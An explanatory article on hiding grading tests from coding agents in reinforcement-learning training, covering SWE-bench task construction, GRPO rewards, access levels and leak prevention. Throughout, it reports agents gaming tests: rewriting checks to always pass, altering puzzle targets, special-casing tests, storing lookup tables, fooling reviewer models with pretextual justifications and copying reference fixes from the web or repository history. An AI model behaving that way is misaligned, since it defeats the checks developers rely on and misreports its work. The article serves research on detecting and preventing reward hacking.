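# Hiding the Grading Tests from Coding Agents During Training

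## What it means to hide the grading tests from a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by issuing commands to open and edit files, run programs and read the output. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and a numerical reward for each attempt guides the model's next update. For software tasks, the reward usually comes from tests, which are short programs that run the finished code and check whether it behaves as it should. In many training environments, the agent never sees these tests. It receives a description of the problem and a copy of the code, and it has to decide for itself when its work is good enough to submit.

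### One task from issue to reward

Pylint checks Python code and warns about likely mistakes. Its `--notes` option takes a list of tags, such as TODO, and warns about every comment that begins with one of them. A user filed a report, called an issue, on GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code, saying that the option ignored tags made up entirely of punctuation. When the tags were YES and ??? and a file contained the comments "YES: yes" and "???: no", pylint warned about the first comment but not the second.

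In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave this issue to an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo and published the full record of its work. The agent had the issue text, a copy of pylint from before the fix, the Linux command line and some extra commands for searching, viewing and editing files. It first put the two comments into a new file, test.py, and ran pylint on it, which produced the single warning the user had described. Two searches for "--notes" failed because the search tool parsed the leading dashes as one of its own options. A search for "notes" then found 24 matches in 11 files, and the agent opened the most likely one.

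The bug was in a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, which required a word boundary after the tag. No word boundary exists between a question mark and a colon. The agent rewrote the pattern so that any non-word character, or the end of the text, could follow the tag. It ran pylint on test.py again, saw both warnings, deleted the file and submitted its change.

The evaluation program used the grading tests only after this. Their outcome decides the agent's reward or score, and they are hidden tests if the agent can neither read nor run them while it works. The program took a clean copy of the old code, added the tests, applied the agent's change and ran everything, and the change passed. Yang and colleagues were measuring a finished agent, so the result went into a benchmark score. In a training environment of the same design, the result would be the reward, with 1 if all the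 grading tests pass and 0 if any fail.

A rollout is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the submission. Many rollouts fail. On a task from the algebra library SymPy, the same agent reproduced the bug in a script within a few steps, but then scrolled through a file of more than 3,000 lines until its budget ran out, and submitted nothing. If the reward is either 1 or 0, this rollout gets 0, with no credit for reproducing the bug.

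Pylint's developers had already fixed the bug. Their change is called the reference fix, or gold patch. Unlike the agent's, it allows only a colon, white space or the end of the text after a tag. A comment that begins "TODO-list" therefore triggers a warning under the agent's pattern, as it did before, but not under the developers' pattern. The issue doesn't specify whether such comments should trigger a warning, and both versions passed the tests. Yang and colleagues note that the agent's pattern may have side effects that the tests do not catch.

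### Where the grading tests come from

Programming contests judge entries on tests that contestants cannot see. Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) kept this arrangement in *RLEF*, where they trained language models on contest problems. The models saw results on a few public tests, but the reward also depended on private ones. Contest organisers write these tests specifically to judge entries, whereas tests for bugs in real software have to come from elsewhere.

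Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, found them in pull requests, the packages of changes that contributors submit to a project. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed test files. A script then cut each pull request in two. Changes to files with a word such as "test" in their path became the test patch, and the rest became the reference fix. Jimenez and colleagues ran the tests once without the reference fix and once with it, and sorted them by the two results:

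- A fail-to-pass test fails on the original code and must pass after a correct fix. It checks whether the agent solved the problem.
- A pass-to-pass test passes before the fix and must still pass afterwards. It checks whether the agent broke something that used to work.

SWE-bench keeps a task only if it has at least one fail-to-pass test. It also drops tasks whose tests call functions or classes that first appear in the reference fix, since an agent would have no way to know their names. This leaves 2,294 tasks. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. An agent resolves a task only if all of the task's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass, and a test that yields no result counts as failed.

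This procedure shows that the reference fix earns the reward and that the untouched code does not. As Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, it shows nothing about the other changes an agent might submit. The grading tests may reject a correct fix (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). A fix counts as correct here if it resolves the problem as the task describes it and breaks no existing behaviour. Tests may also check details that the agent could work out from the repository, such as a naming convention. Both errors matter more in training than in an examination, because the model learns from them. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes false positives as reinforcing incorrect behaviour and false negatives as penalising correct behaviour.

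The first SWE-bench experiments did not use agents. A retrieval program selected files, and the model wrote a patch without running any code, so hiding the tests only served to keep the evaluation fair. Once agents could run code, hiding the tests also affected how they had to work.

Four task collections recur in the research. SWE-bench is the original benchmark. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 of its tasks that software developers screened for clear issue texts and fair tests (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). SWE-bench Pro is a later benchmark of longer tasks, whose issues include additional requirements written by people. SWE-Gym is a set of 2,438 Python tasks from 11 repositories, with runnable environments and tests, for training agents (Pan, Wang and colleagues, *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, 2024).

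Researchers usually report benchmark results as a resolved rate, the share of attempts whose final code passes the grading tests. They also call it pass@1 when each task gets one attempt. Both of the newer benchmarks are disputed. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using Verified and recommended Pro instead, arguing in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. In a later audit, which Zhang and colleagues cite, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken.

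### What the agent still has

The repository's existing tests usually stay in place when the grading tests are hidden, so the agent still has tests to run. In the pylint run, the search for "notes" listed four files from pylint's own test directory. The agent could have run them but never did, so it had no evidence of its own that the new pattern didn't break the rest of pylint.

Visible tests are those the agent can read or run while it works, whether or not they also count for the grade. Visible tests and grading tests overlap more than the phrase "hidden tests" suggests. SWE-bench runs every test in the files that the pull request touched, and many of the pass-to-pass tests in those files were already in the repository. The agent doesn't have the test patch, which contains the new and rewritten tests, normally including the fail-to-pass tests. A later pylint test file, in a copy kept by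 Fuchsia, Google's operating system project, shows what such a test might look like. The test is named `test_non_alphanumeric_codetag` and sets the list of tags to ???. The agent didn't have a test like this while it worked, whether or not this exact test graded the run.

The agent can write its own checks instead. A self-written check is any test, script or printout that the agent creates to see whether its code works. The two-line test.py was a good one because the agent ran it before and after the edit and saw the result change. In another run that Yang and colleagues published, the agent fixed a bug in Requests, a library for sending web requests, and wrote its script only after the edit. The script reported success, but the agent had never seen it fail on the old code, so it could not know whether the script exercised the bug. Both submissions passed the hidden tests. The reward depends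 on the final code, so it is the same whether the agent wrote a careful check, a weak one or none.

### From reward to training

To learn from rewards of 1 and 0, the training program needs a standard of comparison. GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, takes it from the agent's other attempts at the same task. The agent makes several rollouts of one task, which together form a group, and each rollout receives an advantage. In its simplest form this is the rollout's reward minus the group's mean reward:

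A_i = r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n) / n

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i and n is the number of rollouts in the group. The original version of GRPO also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose two of eight rollouts pass. The mean is 0.25, so each successful rollout has an advantage of +0.75 and each failed one has an advantage of −0.25. The update makes the actions in the successful rollouts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. All the steps of a rollout share its advantage, so the update reinforces a useful check and a pointless detour equally if they occur in the same passing rollout.

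If all eight rollouts fail, the mean is 0 and so is every advantage. Every advantage is also 0 if all eight pass. In both cases the agent learns nothing from the group, and the computer time for eight attempts is wasted.

### Reasons for hiding the tests, and the price

An agent that can read the grading tests can write code that passes them without doing the task as described. This is called test overfitting. In its crudest form, the program recognises a test's input and returns the expected output. Gehring and colleagues withheld their private tests partly to stop models from copying expected outputs from the feedback. Test overfitting can also be a form of reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing the task as intended.

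An automated review in *The Verification Horizon* flagged overfitting to visible tests in 30% of a Qwen model's training rollouts. Those rollouts passed the grading tests 51.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all rollouts. The pass rate may be lower because code fitted to visible tests often fails the rest, but harder tasks could also produce both more overfitting and more failures.

Hiding the grading tests protects only the checks that the agent cannot guess. In one SymPy task, which OpenAI presents as a good example of clarity, the issue reports a crash on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)", and the fail-to-pass test checks the same input. Every correct solution would pass this test, but so would a patch that handled only this expression, and the agent could write that patch from the issue text alone.

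The other reason to hide the tests is that it changes how the agent works. An agent that can run the grading tests can keep editing its code until they pass, so it knows when to stop. Without them, it has to work out from the issue what the code should do, write a case that would expose a failure, and judge the result. A programmer with a new bug report is usually in the same position, because the test for that bug doesn't exist yet. Training agents this way may make them better at checking their work, but the pylint run is not evidence of that, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote its check without any training in this environment, using what it already knew and the instructions in its prompt.

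However, hiding the tests risks making the reward depend on something the agent was never told. In a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user filed an issue asking why a function ignores its `copy` argument. The hidden test passes only if the code gives a deprecation warning in the exact words the developers had settled on while discussing the pull request. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible for an agent that sees only the issue.

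Hiding the tests also makes fewer rollouts succeed, which can leave GRPO with nothing to learn from. Zhang and colleagues describe a task from Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, in which the model has to make the code raise a missing error. The hidden test also requires the exact error message, which the issue does not give. A model with nine billion parameters failed all eight attempts, so every advantage in such a group would be zero. After they added one sentence with the message to the task, the model passed seven out of eight times. In a group with that result, each success has an advantage of +0.125 and the one failure has an advantage of −0.875.

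They changed the task description and left the tests hidden, so the jump measures the effect of one missing fact rather than the effect of hiding the tests. A visible test would also have revealed the message, and it would have helped with ordinary mistakes, which an agent can correct once it sees a test fail. Gehring and colleagues found on contest problems that feedback from a larger set of tests can raise a model's performance.

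## Choosing how much of the tests the agent may see

Developers of training environments can hide the grading tests entirely or give the agent some access to them. The agent may be able to edit the tests, read and run them without changing them, or see only a few. In some environments, the agent gets the tests instead of a written task. With more access, the agent learns more about what its code should do, but it also has more ways to earn the reward without doing the task.

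| Access to the grading tests | What the agent can learn | What it can exploit | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and write | The exact results expected, and whether its code gives them | It can rewrite or delete tests, or fit its code to them | Research on reward hacking |
| Read-only | The same | It can fit its code to the tests | Thorough, reliable tests, and practice in working with an existing test suite |
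| A few shown, the rest hidden | The format, some expected results and early warning of mistakes | It can memorise the tests shown, which earns nothing if the hidden ones differ enough | Tasks with enough tests to divide |
| Tests as the specification | The required behaviour, without a written description | It can fit its code to the tests | Automatically generated tasks that have no trustworthy description |
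| All hidden | Only what the description, the code and its own checks reveal | It can guess obvious tests or find leaked ones | Practice in working from a description that covers everything the tests require |

"All hidden" is rarely complete, since the repository's existing tests usually stay in place.

### Tests the agent can edit

Write access to the tests is dangerous in training because the update reinforces whatever earned the reward. Suppose one of eight rollouts rewrites a failing test so that it always passes, while the other seven try to fix the code and fail. If the grading program runs the rewritten test, GRPO gives the tampering rollout an advantage of +0.875 and each of the others −0.125. If the program first restores the original test file, all eight rollouts get a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

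*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment for studying this kind of tampering. In each arithmetic puzzle, the model must combine the given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. The model receives two files and may rewrite both. The file solution.py holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and test.py checks the answer. Apart from a basic reward for correct formatting, the training reward depends on whether test.py passes. Khalifa and colleagues also checked every answer against the original puzzle but kept this result out of the reward. They counted a rollout as reward hacking if it passed test.py without solving the original puzzle.

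Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with GRPO. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack, and the other six got better at the puzzle. The results changed when the models first learned from about 15,600 example solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. All of these solutions had passed test.py, but about 1.2% had done so by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to hack before, ended up hacking in 96% of its answers, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. Write access therefore does not lead every model to hack, but a small share of cheating examples can be enough to make a model start.

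The two models that Khalifa and colleagues examined most closely cheated in different ways. The 7B model replaced the check in test.py with one that always returned True. The 3B model instead changed the target in solution.py to a number it could reach. Making test.py read-only would have stopped only the first method, because the 3B model had to be able to edit solution.py. Khalifa and colleagues note that hiding the tests would rule out the route they studied, but this would stop the 3B model's method only if the hidden check kept its own copy of the puzzle. Developers therefore also have to protect the data and settings that the tests rely on.

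Cheating on the puzzle also carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Khalifa and colleagues showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. A language model then judged which of the solutions that passed the visible tests had cheated, for example by copying expected values into the code. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 3% of these solutions cheated before the puzzle training and 38% after it. Khalifa and colleagues then repeated the training with a deduction from the reward for each hack. Cheating on HumanEval fell as the deduction grew, down to 15%. These runs used the same starting examples and puzzles, so much of the increase probably came from rewarding the hacks rather than from the extra training itself. Khalifa and colleagues did not train a version with read-only or hidden tests, which would have shown how much access to the tests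 matters by itself.

Agents in larger environments also try to tamper. The automated review of Qwen rollouts in *The Verification Horizon* flagged tampering with the tests in 3.7% of training rollouts and tampering with the evaluation program in 8.3%. The first group passed 47.3% of the time and the second 41.5%, compared with 60.0% for all rollouts. The Qwen Team had already closed several known loopholes, and it takes the low pass rates as a sign that this reduced the benefit of tampering. The rates might also be low because agents tamper more on harder tasks.

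An agent sometimes has good reason to edit a test, for instance when a fix deliberately changes what a function returns. The developer can let the agent edit its working copy of the tests and grade with the originals, so that the edits don't affect the grade.

### Reading the tests without changing them

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) make the most direct comparison of access levels in *ImpossibleBench*. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter a test in each task so that it contradicted the task's description. In one version, the altered test expects a wrong result. In the other, an added check requires a different result for the same input as an existing check, so no ordinary program can pass both. The researchers told the agents not to modify the tests and to stop if they found the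 tests flawed, so any pass counts as cheating. After Zhong and colleagues removed alterations that didn't work as intended, 349 SWE-bench tasks remained in each version.

In the standard set-up, agents could read, run and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times. After each submission, they learned which tests had failed. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a wrong expected result and 54% of those with contradictory checks. It passed only 2.9% of the contest problems with a wrong expected result.

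Some agents edited the test, and others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the result needed to pass. In a task from the web framework Django, where one error code had to equal two different strings, GPT-5 created a type of value that counts as equal to any string. Claude Sonnet 3.7 added a counter to a database function so that the second call with the same input gave a different answer. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing tests (more than 79% of cases), while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

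Zhong and colleagues then varied the agents' access to the tests on the SWE-bench tasks. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to near zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Performance on those tasks recovered with read-only access, where the scoring program restored any test file the agent had changed. Read-only access worked particularly well against Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mostly by editing tests, but it did not stop agents from special-casing a test or redefining what counts as equal.

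The near-zero figure is weak evidence about the agents' honesty. If the description implies that a function should return 2 and an altered test requires 3, an agent that can't see the test has no reason to return 3. Most of the few passes under hidden tests seemed to come from solutions general enough to accommodate unexpected tests. The experiment used the same models in all three conditions, with no training in between. Hiding the tests removed the opportunity to cheat, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the agents would behave better if they could see the tests again.

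Removing the opportunity to cheat still helps during training, because GRPO can't reinforce a cheat that never succeeds. To find out whether an agent trained this way later cheats less when it can see the tests, someone would have to train the same model on the same tasks at each level of access and then give every version visible tests. Neither Zhong and colleagues nor Khalifa and colleagues did this.

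The drop on the original tasks may come from missing details, like the error message in the Moto task, or from ordinary mistakes that a visible test would have exposed. The comparison doesn't separate these causes, though missing details call for better descriptions and ordinary mistakes call for the agent to check its own work more carefully.

Even with read-only tests, developers still have to choose how much feedback the agent gets on its submissions. Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks with open tests from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%. These changes can't be compared directly, because agents can solve the ordinary tasks honestly but not the contradictory ones. Zhong and colleagues also found cheating among the passing attempts on ordinary tasks, so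 part of the three-point gain may come from cheating.

Instructions also affected how often models cheated. On contradictory contest problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% of the time under one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, a strict prompt only lowered its rate from 66% to 54%. Letting agents flag the task for human attention and quit worked better there. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. These results are for finished models. In training, an agent that stops and reports a bad test would get no reward unless the developer added one for it.

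A developer who leaves the tests readable can have another model review each rollout for cheating, but with older models as reviewers, many cheats would still have earned the reward. When Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 as reviewers, the models detected 86–89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. Some agents had justified a wrong result as "backward compatibility", and the reviewer accepted the explanation.

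### Showing a few tests and hiding the rest

A developer can keep some of the benefit of visible tests by showing the agent some tests and keeping others hidden for grading. Gehring and colleagues used this design for contest problems in 2024. Their model had no command line. It wrote a complete program, which the training system ran on the public tests. If any failed, the model saw the input, the expected output and its program's output or error message, and could try again, up to a total of three attempts. The reward was 1 if the final program passed all the public and private tests and −1 otherwise.

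Gehring and colleagues kept the public tests separate from the grading tests to save time and to stop the agent from copying expected outputs. Running a full test suite after every attempt takes a lot of computing, so a small public set makes each round faster.

The training raised the share of test problems solved by Llama 3.1 8B from 10.5% to 16.0%. For the 70B model, the share rose from 27.5% to 40.1% in the paper's main results, although the paper elsewhere gives the final figure as 38.0%. Feedback from the public tests seems to have mattered a good deal, since the 8B model reached only 10.9% when Gehring and colleagues trained it with the same reward but without that feedback. The comparison slightly exaggerates the value of feedback, because the model without it had to write three programs every time and could replace a correct one with a wrong one. In a separate trial, the trained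 models repaired far fewer of their errors when given feedback from an unrelated problem, so they had learned to use the content of the feedback and were not just benefiting from extra attempts.

All this came from very few visible tests. The validation and test problems had between one and seven public tests each, and the median was one. To see whether more would help, Gehring and colleagues ran each attempt on 20 tests, including private ones, and reported up to eight failures to the model. They did this only with models that had finished training. The results, as percentages of problems solved, were mixed:

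| Model and problem set | Feedback from public tests | Feedback from private tests too |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, validation | 17.2 | 18.1 |
| 8B, test | 16.0 | 14.4 |
| 70B, validation | 37.5 | 40.4 |
| 70B, test | 38.0 | 41.2 |

The last row uses the lower of the two figures for the 70B model. With the higher figure, the gain shrinks from 3.2 points to 1.1. Showing many more tests, including some that decided the score, therefore helped the larger model a little but did not reliably help the smaller one.

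An agent with a command line has less need for a public set because it can write and run its own checks. Tests for software tasks are also harder to split into public and hidden sets than tests for contest problems. The median SWE-bench task has only one fail-to-pass test. If the developer shows that test to the agent, the only tests left to hide are pass-to-pass tests, which check whether the change broke something else. To split the tests that check the fix, the developer would have to write more of them or choose tasks that come with several.

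The hidden tests also have to demand more than the visible ones do. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied what happens when an agent works towards visible tests alone. They wrote 30 tasks, from a small parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has a written specification and on average 59 visible and 93 hidden tests. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. For a database, a visible test might check that the program can join two tables, and a hidden one might join two tables, group the result and filter it. Zhao and colleagues measure the gap

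Δ = s_visible − s_hidden

where each s is the share of tests passed.

The agents ran the visible tests repeatedly, and a search program chose which version of the code to develop further. Nearly all the agents came close to a full score on the visible tests, whatever the underlying model, but their hidden scores varied much more. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, had smaller gaps between the two scores, though even the strongest had some gap. Gaps were larger on longer tasks, reaching at most 21 points when the reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines and 100 points when it had more than 25,000. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length, though the relationship is loose (R² = 0.21).

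Zhao and colleagues call this difference the reward hacking gap, but deliberate cheating explains little of it. More often, the agent had built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join. An agent that made an honest but incomplete attempt would show a gap as well, because combining features is harder than building them one by one. Zhao and colleagues did not run agents without visible tests, so their results don't show how much of the gap the visible tests caused. In EvilGenie, another reward hacking benchmark, hidden tests were also an imperfect detector, and language-model judges identified reward hacking better.

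The clearest case of cheating involved a C compiler. An agent compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table and wrote a program that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program chose the lookup table because it used only the visible score.

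Grading on the hidden tests would remove the lookup table's advantage, but it might not reward the real compiler. If the reward is 1 only when every test passes, both programs get 0. The real compiler would earn more only if the developer gave partial credit for the share of hidden tests passed. On long tasks, the form of the reward therefore matters as much as the choice of tests to hide.

Zhao and colleagues also tried adding visible tests that combine features, while leaving the hidden tests unchanged. On the SQL database task the gap fell from 35 to 9 points, but this task has only 11 hidden tests, so the improvement is about three tests. On the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. More visible tests help if the agent could have built the right thing but didn't know it had to, and help less if the task is too difficult.

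A visible set can also leave out a whole class of requirements. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision, guided by a large public suite that contained only valid C programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of their visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs, which the compiler accepted when it should have reported an error. A good visible set should include at least one example of each kind of behaviour that the hidden tests check.

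### Tests as the specification

Tests can also define the task. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to create bugs and to repair them. To create a bug, the model explores a repository, works out how to run the tests and breaks some of the code. It then weakens or removes tests so that the remaining ones no longer reveal the bug. To repair a bug, the model receives the broken code and the test changes in reverse, which show the missing checks. It gets no issue text and must make the code satisfy those checks.

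This design hides very little because the agent has everything it needs to reconstruct the removed checks. The program restores the original test files before grading, so tampering with them doesn't affect the grade, but the agent can still write code that fits only the cases it has seen.

Wei and colleagues chose tests over written issues because a program can verify tests by running them but cannot easily judge whether a generated description is good. A bug counts as valid only if enough tests pass on the original code and fail on the broken code, and if weakening the tests makes some of those failures disappear. Another check restores the changed files one at a time. If restoring a file makes no failing test pass, that file was not part of the bug, and the program rejects the task.

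They also reward the bug-creating role for choosing a suitable difficulty. If s is the share of repair attempts that succeed, the reward is

- −1 if the bug fails the checks;
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1;
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise.

A bug that a quarter of the attempts repair earns a reward of 0.55, and one that three quarters repair earns −0.35. In practice, a simpler reward based only on whether the bug was valid did almost as well.

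Training started from a version of Code World Model, Meta's 32-billion-parameter coding model, that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. It raised the share of issues the model resolved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro. Both benchmarks use written issues, which this training did not include, so a model can learn from visible tests and still improve at tasks described in writing.

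It also did better throughout training than a version trained on human-written issues and their tests. The two versions differed not only in whether the tests were visible but also in where their tasks came from and whether the tasks changed as the model improved, so the comparison does not show that visible tests are better than hidden ones. The changing tasks seem to have been important, since a model that Wei and colleagues trained only to repair a fixed collection of bugs from earlier runs did worse than the one that kept creating new bugs.

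The paper attributes the gains to the model learning to write code that passes tests. That skill is useful, but a higher resolved rate does not show whether the model also learned to devise its own checks when none are supplied. The design suits developers who want many tasks from repositories without usable issues, but it gives the agent less practice in deciding what correct behaviour is, because the tests already define it.

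### Hiding everything, and what developers reported in 2026

Hiding all the new tests is the hardest of the five arrangements for the agent. It also makes the quality of the task description most important, because any unusual name or message that the tests require has to appear in the description or the repository.

Several training reports from 2026 describe hiding the relevant tests while leaving the agent a way to check its work. In *CodeMidas* (2026), for example, the agent has to rebuild functionality deleted from a working project. The preparation removes the original tests for that functionality, along with compiled files and cached copies that could reveal the deleted code. It keeps the packages, supporting test data and build tools, so the agent can still build and run its own version.

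*GLM-5* (2026) describes more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages, each with fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. The task texts include the requirements an agent needs to match the test patch. The same remedy helped in the Moto task. Stating the requirements makes the reward fairer without revealing the tests, though a very detailed list would leave the agent less to work out.

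Other measures prevent tampering and copying. *Maco-RL* (2026) isolates and restores protected test files so that an agent's changes to them cannot affect its score. Restoring a file makes edits harmless, but only isolation or removal can stop the agent from reading it. *The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, lists visible tests among the leaks that an environment can contain, along with repository history that includes the later fix. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that blocks commands containing both a link to the repository and a tool for downloading from it. This filter protects the reference fix, which would help the agent at least as much as the tests would.

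Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes a broader reward that covers the code's correctness, its brevity and how well it follows good engineering practice. The team also writes that a strong software agent must "write its own tests". The main text doesn't specify whether the agent could see the tests that determined correctness, so Composer 2's results aren't evidence for either hiding or showing them.

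## Keeping hidden tests hidden while leaving the agent able to check its work

Deleting the new test files from the agent's copy of a project does not hide them if the agent can reach another copy. Most training tasks come from bugs that developers fixed in public, so the fix and its tests may also be in the project's history, on the web or elsewhere on the machine. But isolating the agent so strictly that it cannot run the project leaves it no way to check its work.

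### Building and grading a task

Each rollout runs in a container, an isolated environment started from a stored image of files and installed software. The procedure below combines steps from several training and evaluation reports.

1. Remove the grading tests from the starting image, along with any data files that only they use. Otherwise the agent can read the expected results and fit its code to them. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired edition of SWE-bench Pro, had to fix 40 images that contained leaked test files or lacked the standard instructions.

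2. Keep the project's existing tests and install everything they need to run. If they don't run, the agent can edit the code but can't find out whether it broke anything. In their training framework, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARCTIC-SWE*, also use the prompt to ask the agent to run a relevant public test before it submits.

3. Remove later versions of the project from the repository's history. A repository stores each saved version as a commit. Setting a copy back to an old commit usually leaves the newer ones in place, so the agent could find the reference fix and its tests without any internet connection.

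4. Restrict the network. With open access, the agent can look up the accepted pull request on the project's public page.

5. Save the agent's changes as a patch when it submits. Without a saved patch, the grading program cannot separate the fix from everything else the agent changed in the container. The patch has to include new files, or a correct fix that adds one will fail.

6. Apply the patch to a fresh copy of the image, add the hidden tests, run them and throw the copy away. If the tests run in the agent's own container, leftover changes can decide the grade. The original SWE-bench Pro program worked this way and restored only the test files. Dan and colleagues showed that a scripted agent could get full marks there without editing any source code, by altering software that the tests relied on.

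7. Before training, grade the reference fix and the unchanged code. The fix must pass and the unchanged code must fail. Without this check, some tasks will reject every submission and others will accept every submission, and in both cases GRPO learns nothing. About 15% of the 21,099 candidate tasks that Liu and colleagues collected failed a check of this kind.

A grading script can pass the last check without testing anything, for example by looking for a line of text from the reference fix. *SWE-Universe* (2026) uses an agent to write the grading scripts, so it adds a detector that rejects superficial ones.

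Even on a fresh copy, careless grading can fail an honest agent. In 44 runs on SWE-bench Pro, the agent had changed stored expected outputs that belonged to the hidden tests, so the grading program could not add those tests. In other cases, leftover compiled files made the grading program run the old code instead of the fix. Dan and colleagues' grading program restores every file the hidden tests touch and deletes those compiled files before it runs anything.

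### Other places where the fix can survive

A repository's history and the web often lead to the same fix, so blocking only one of them achieves little. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) reports a task whose description hinted that the bug was a regression, meaning that something that used to work had broken. The agent searched the history for the original fix, found it and passed the developer's test. A human developer would have done the same. An agent can make the reward meaningless without intending to cheat, so an environment cannot rely on the agent's good conduct.

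Turning off internet access is not enough if the agent's image still contains later commits. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports SWE-bench Pro runs without internet access in which the public images could still contain them. It treats the scores from images cleaned of those commits as the better estimate of the models' ability.

Developers can delete only the later commits or replace the whole history with a single new commit. Deleting only the later commits keeps the older history, which may explain why the code looks as it does, but the deletion can fail unnoticed. Liu and colleagues let a rollout continue if part of the clean-up fails, so they check afterwards that no named links to other commits or to an online copy remain. Through this check, they found that an earlier training run had gone 240 steps without the protection.

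A single new commit is easier to verify. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026), a post from Cursor, describes an evaluation set-up that uses this method and restores the original history only for scoring, so that tests run as usual. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also hides the history from the agent during training and restores it when needed for grading.

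Network rules vary more. In the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, the team first removed branches, tags and links to the online repository, but later in training the agent found new ways to reach the fix online. The team considered a complete network ban unreasonable because agents need to install packages and read documentation, so it added the command filter described earlier, which also sends the agent an explanation when it blocks a command. After inspecting rollouts by hand, the team reported that the filter had effectively eliminated the behaviour.

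A filter of this kind catches only the forms of access its developers anticipated. It is safer to block all connections by default and allow only a few. Jain's set-up permits only a list of package registries, the sites from which developers install software. Liu and colleagues allow packages through a controlled connection and enforce the rules outside the container, because the agent can change settings inside it. Every container also checks at the start that it cannot reach certain forbidden addresses, and the rollout stops if it can reach any of them. Package registries can still expose the fix, because a later release of the project may contain it.

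Copies can also remain in installed packages, caches and temporary folders. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) lists these among the places where agents searched. Sometimes the task description reveals too much. Dan and colleagues classified 22 of the 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks mainly as leaks of this kind. They repaired 18 and discarded four.

The harness, the program that connects the model to its tools, can also expose the hidden tests if it changes during training. In *CoHARL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a second model rewrites the harness while the agent trains, and an automatic audit examines each proposed rewrite. In a separate trial, the audit rejected six proposals that would have given the agent access to the hidden tests.

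A container can't remove what a model memorized in earlier training. If that training included a popular project's fix, the model may reproduce the fix without looking anything up. Gui treats this recall as honest work, while *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) lists it as a shortcut.

### How much open access raised scores

Jain had an automated auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 Max. The auditor saw the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the attempt passed. It found that the agent had copied the fix from the public web in 57% of attempts and from the repository's history in 9%. The agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful attempts.

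Cursor then closed both routes and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Opus 4.8 Max dropped 9.1 points and Composer 2.5 dropped 7.5. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on each benchmark, and GPT models generally lost less than the newer Claude models.

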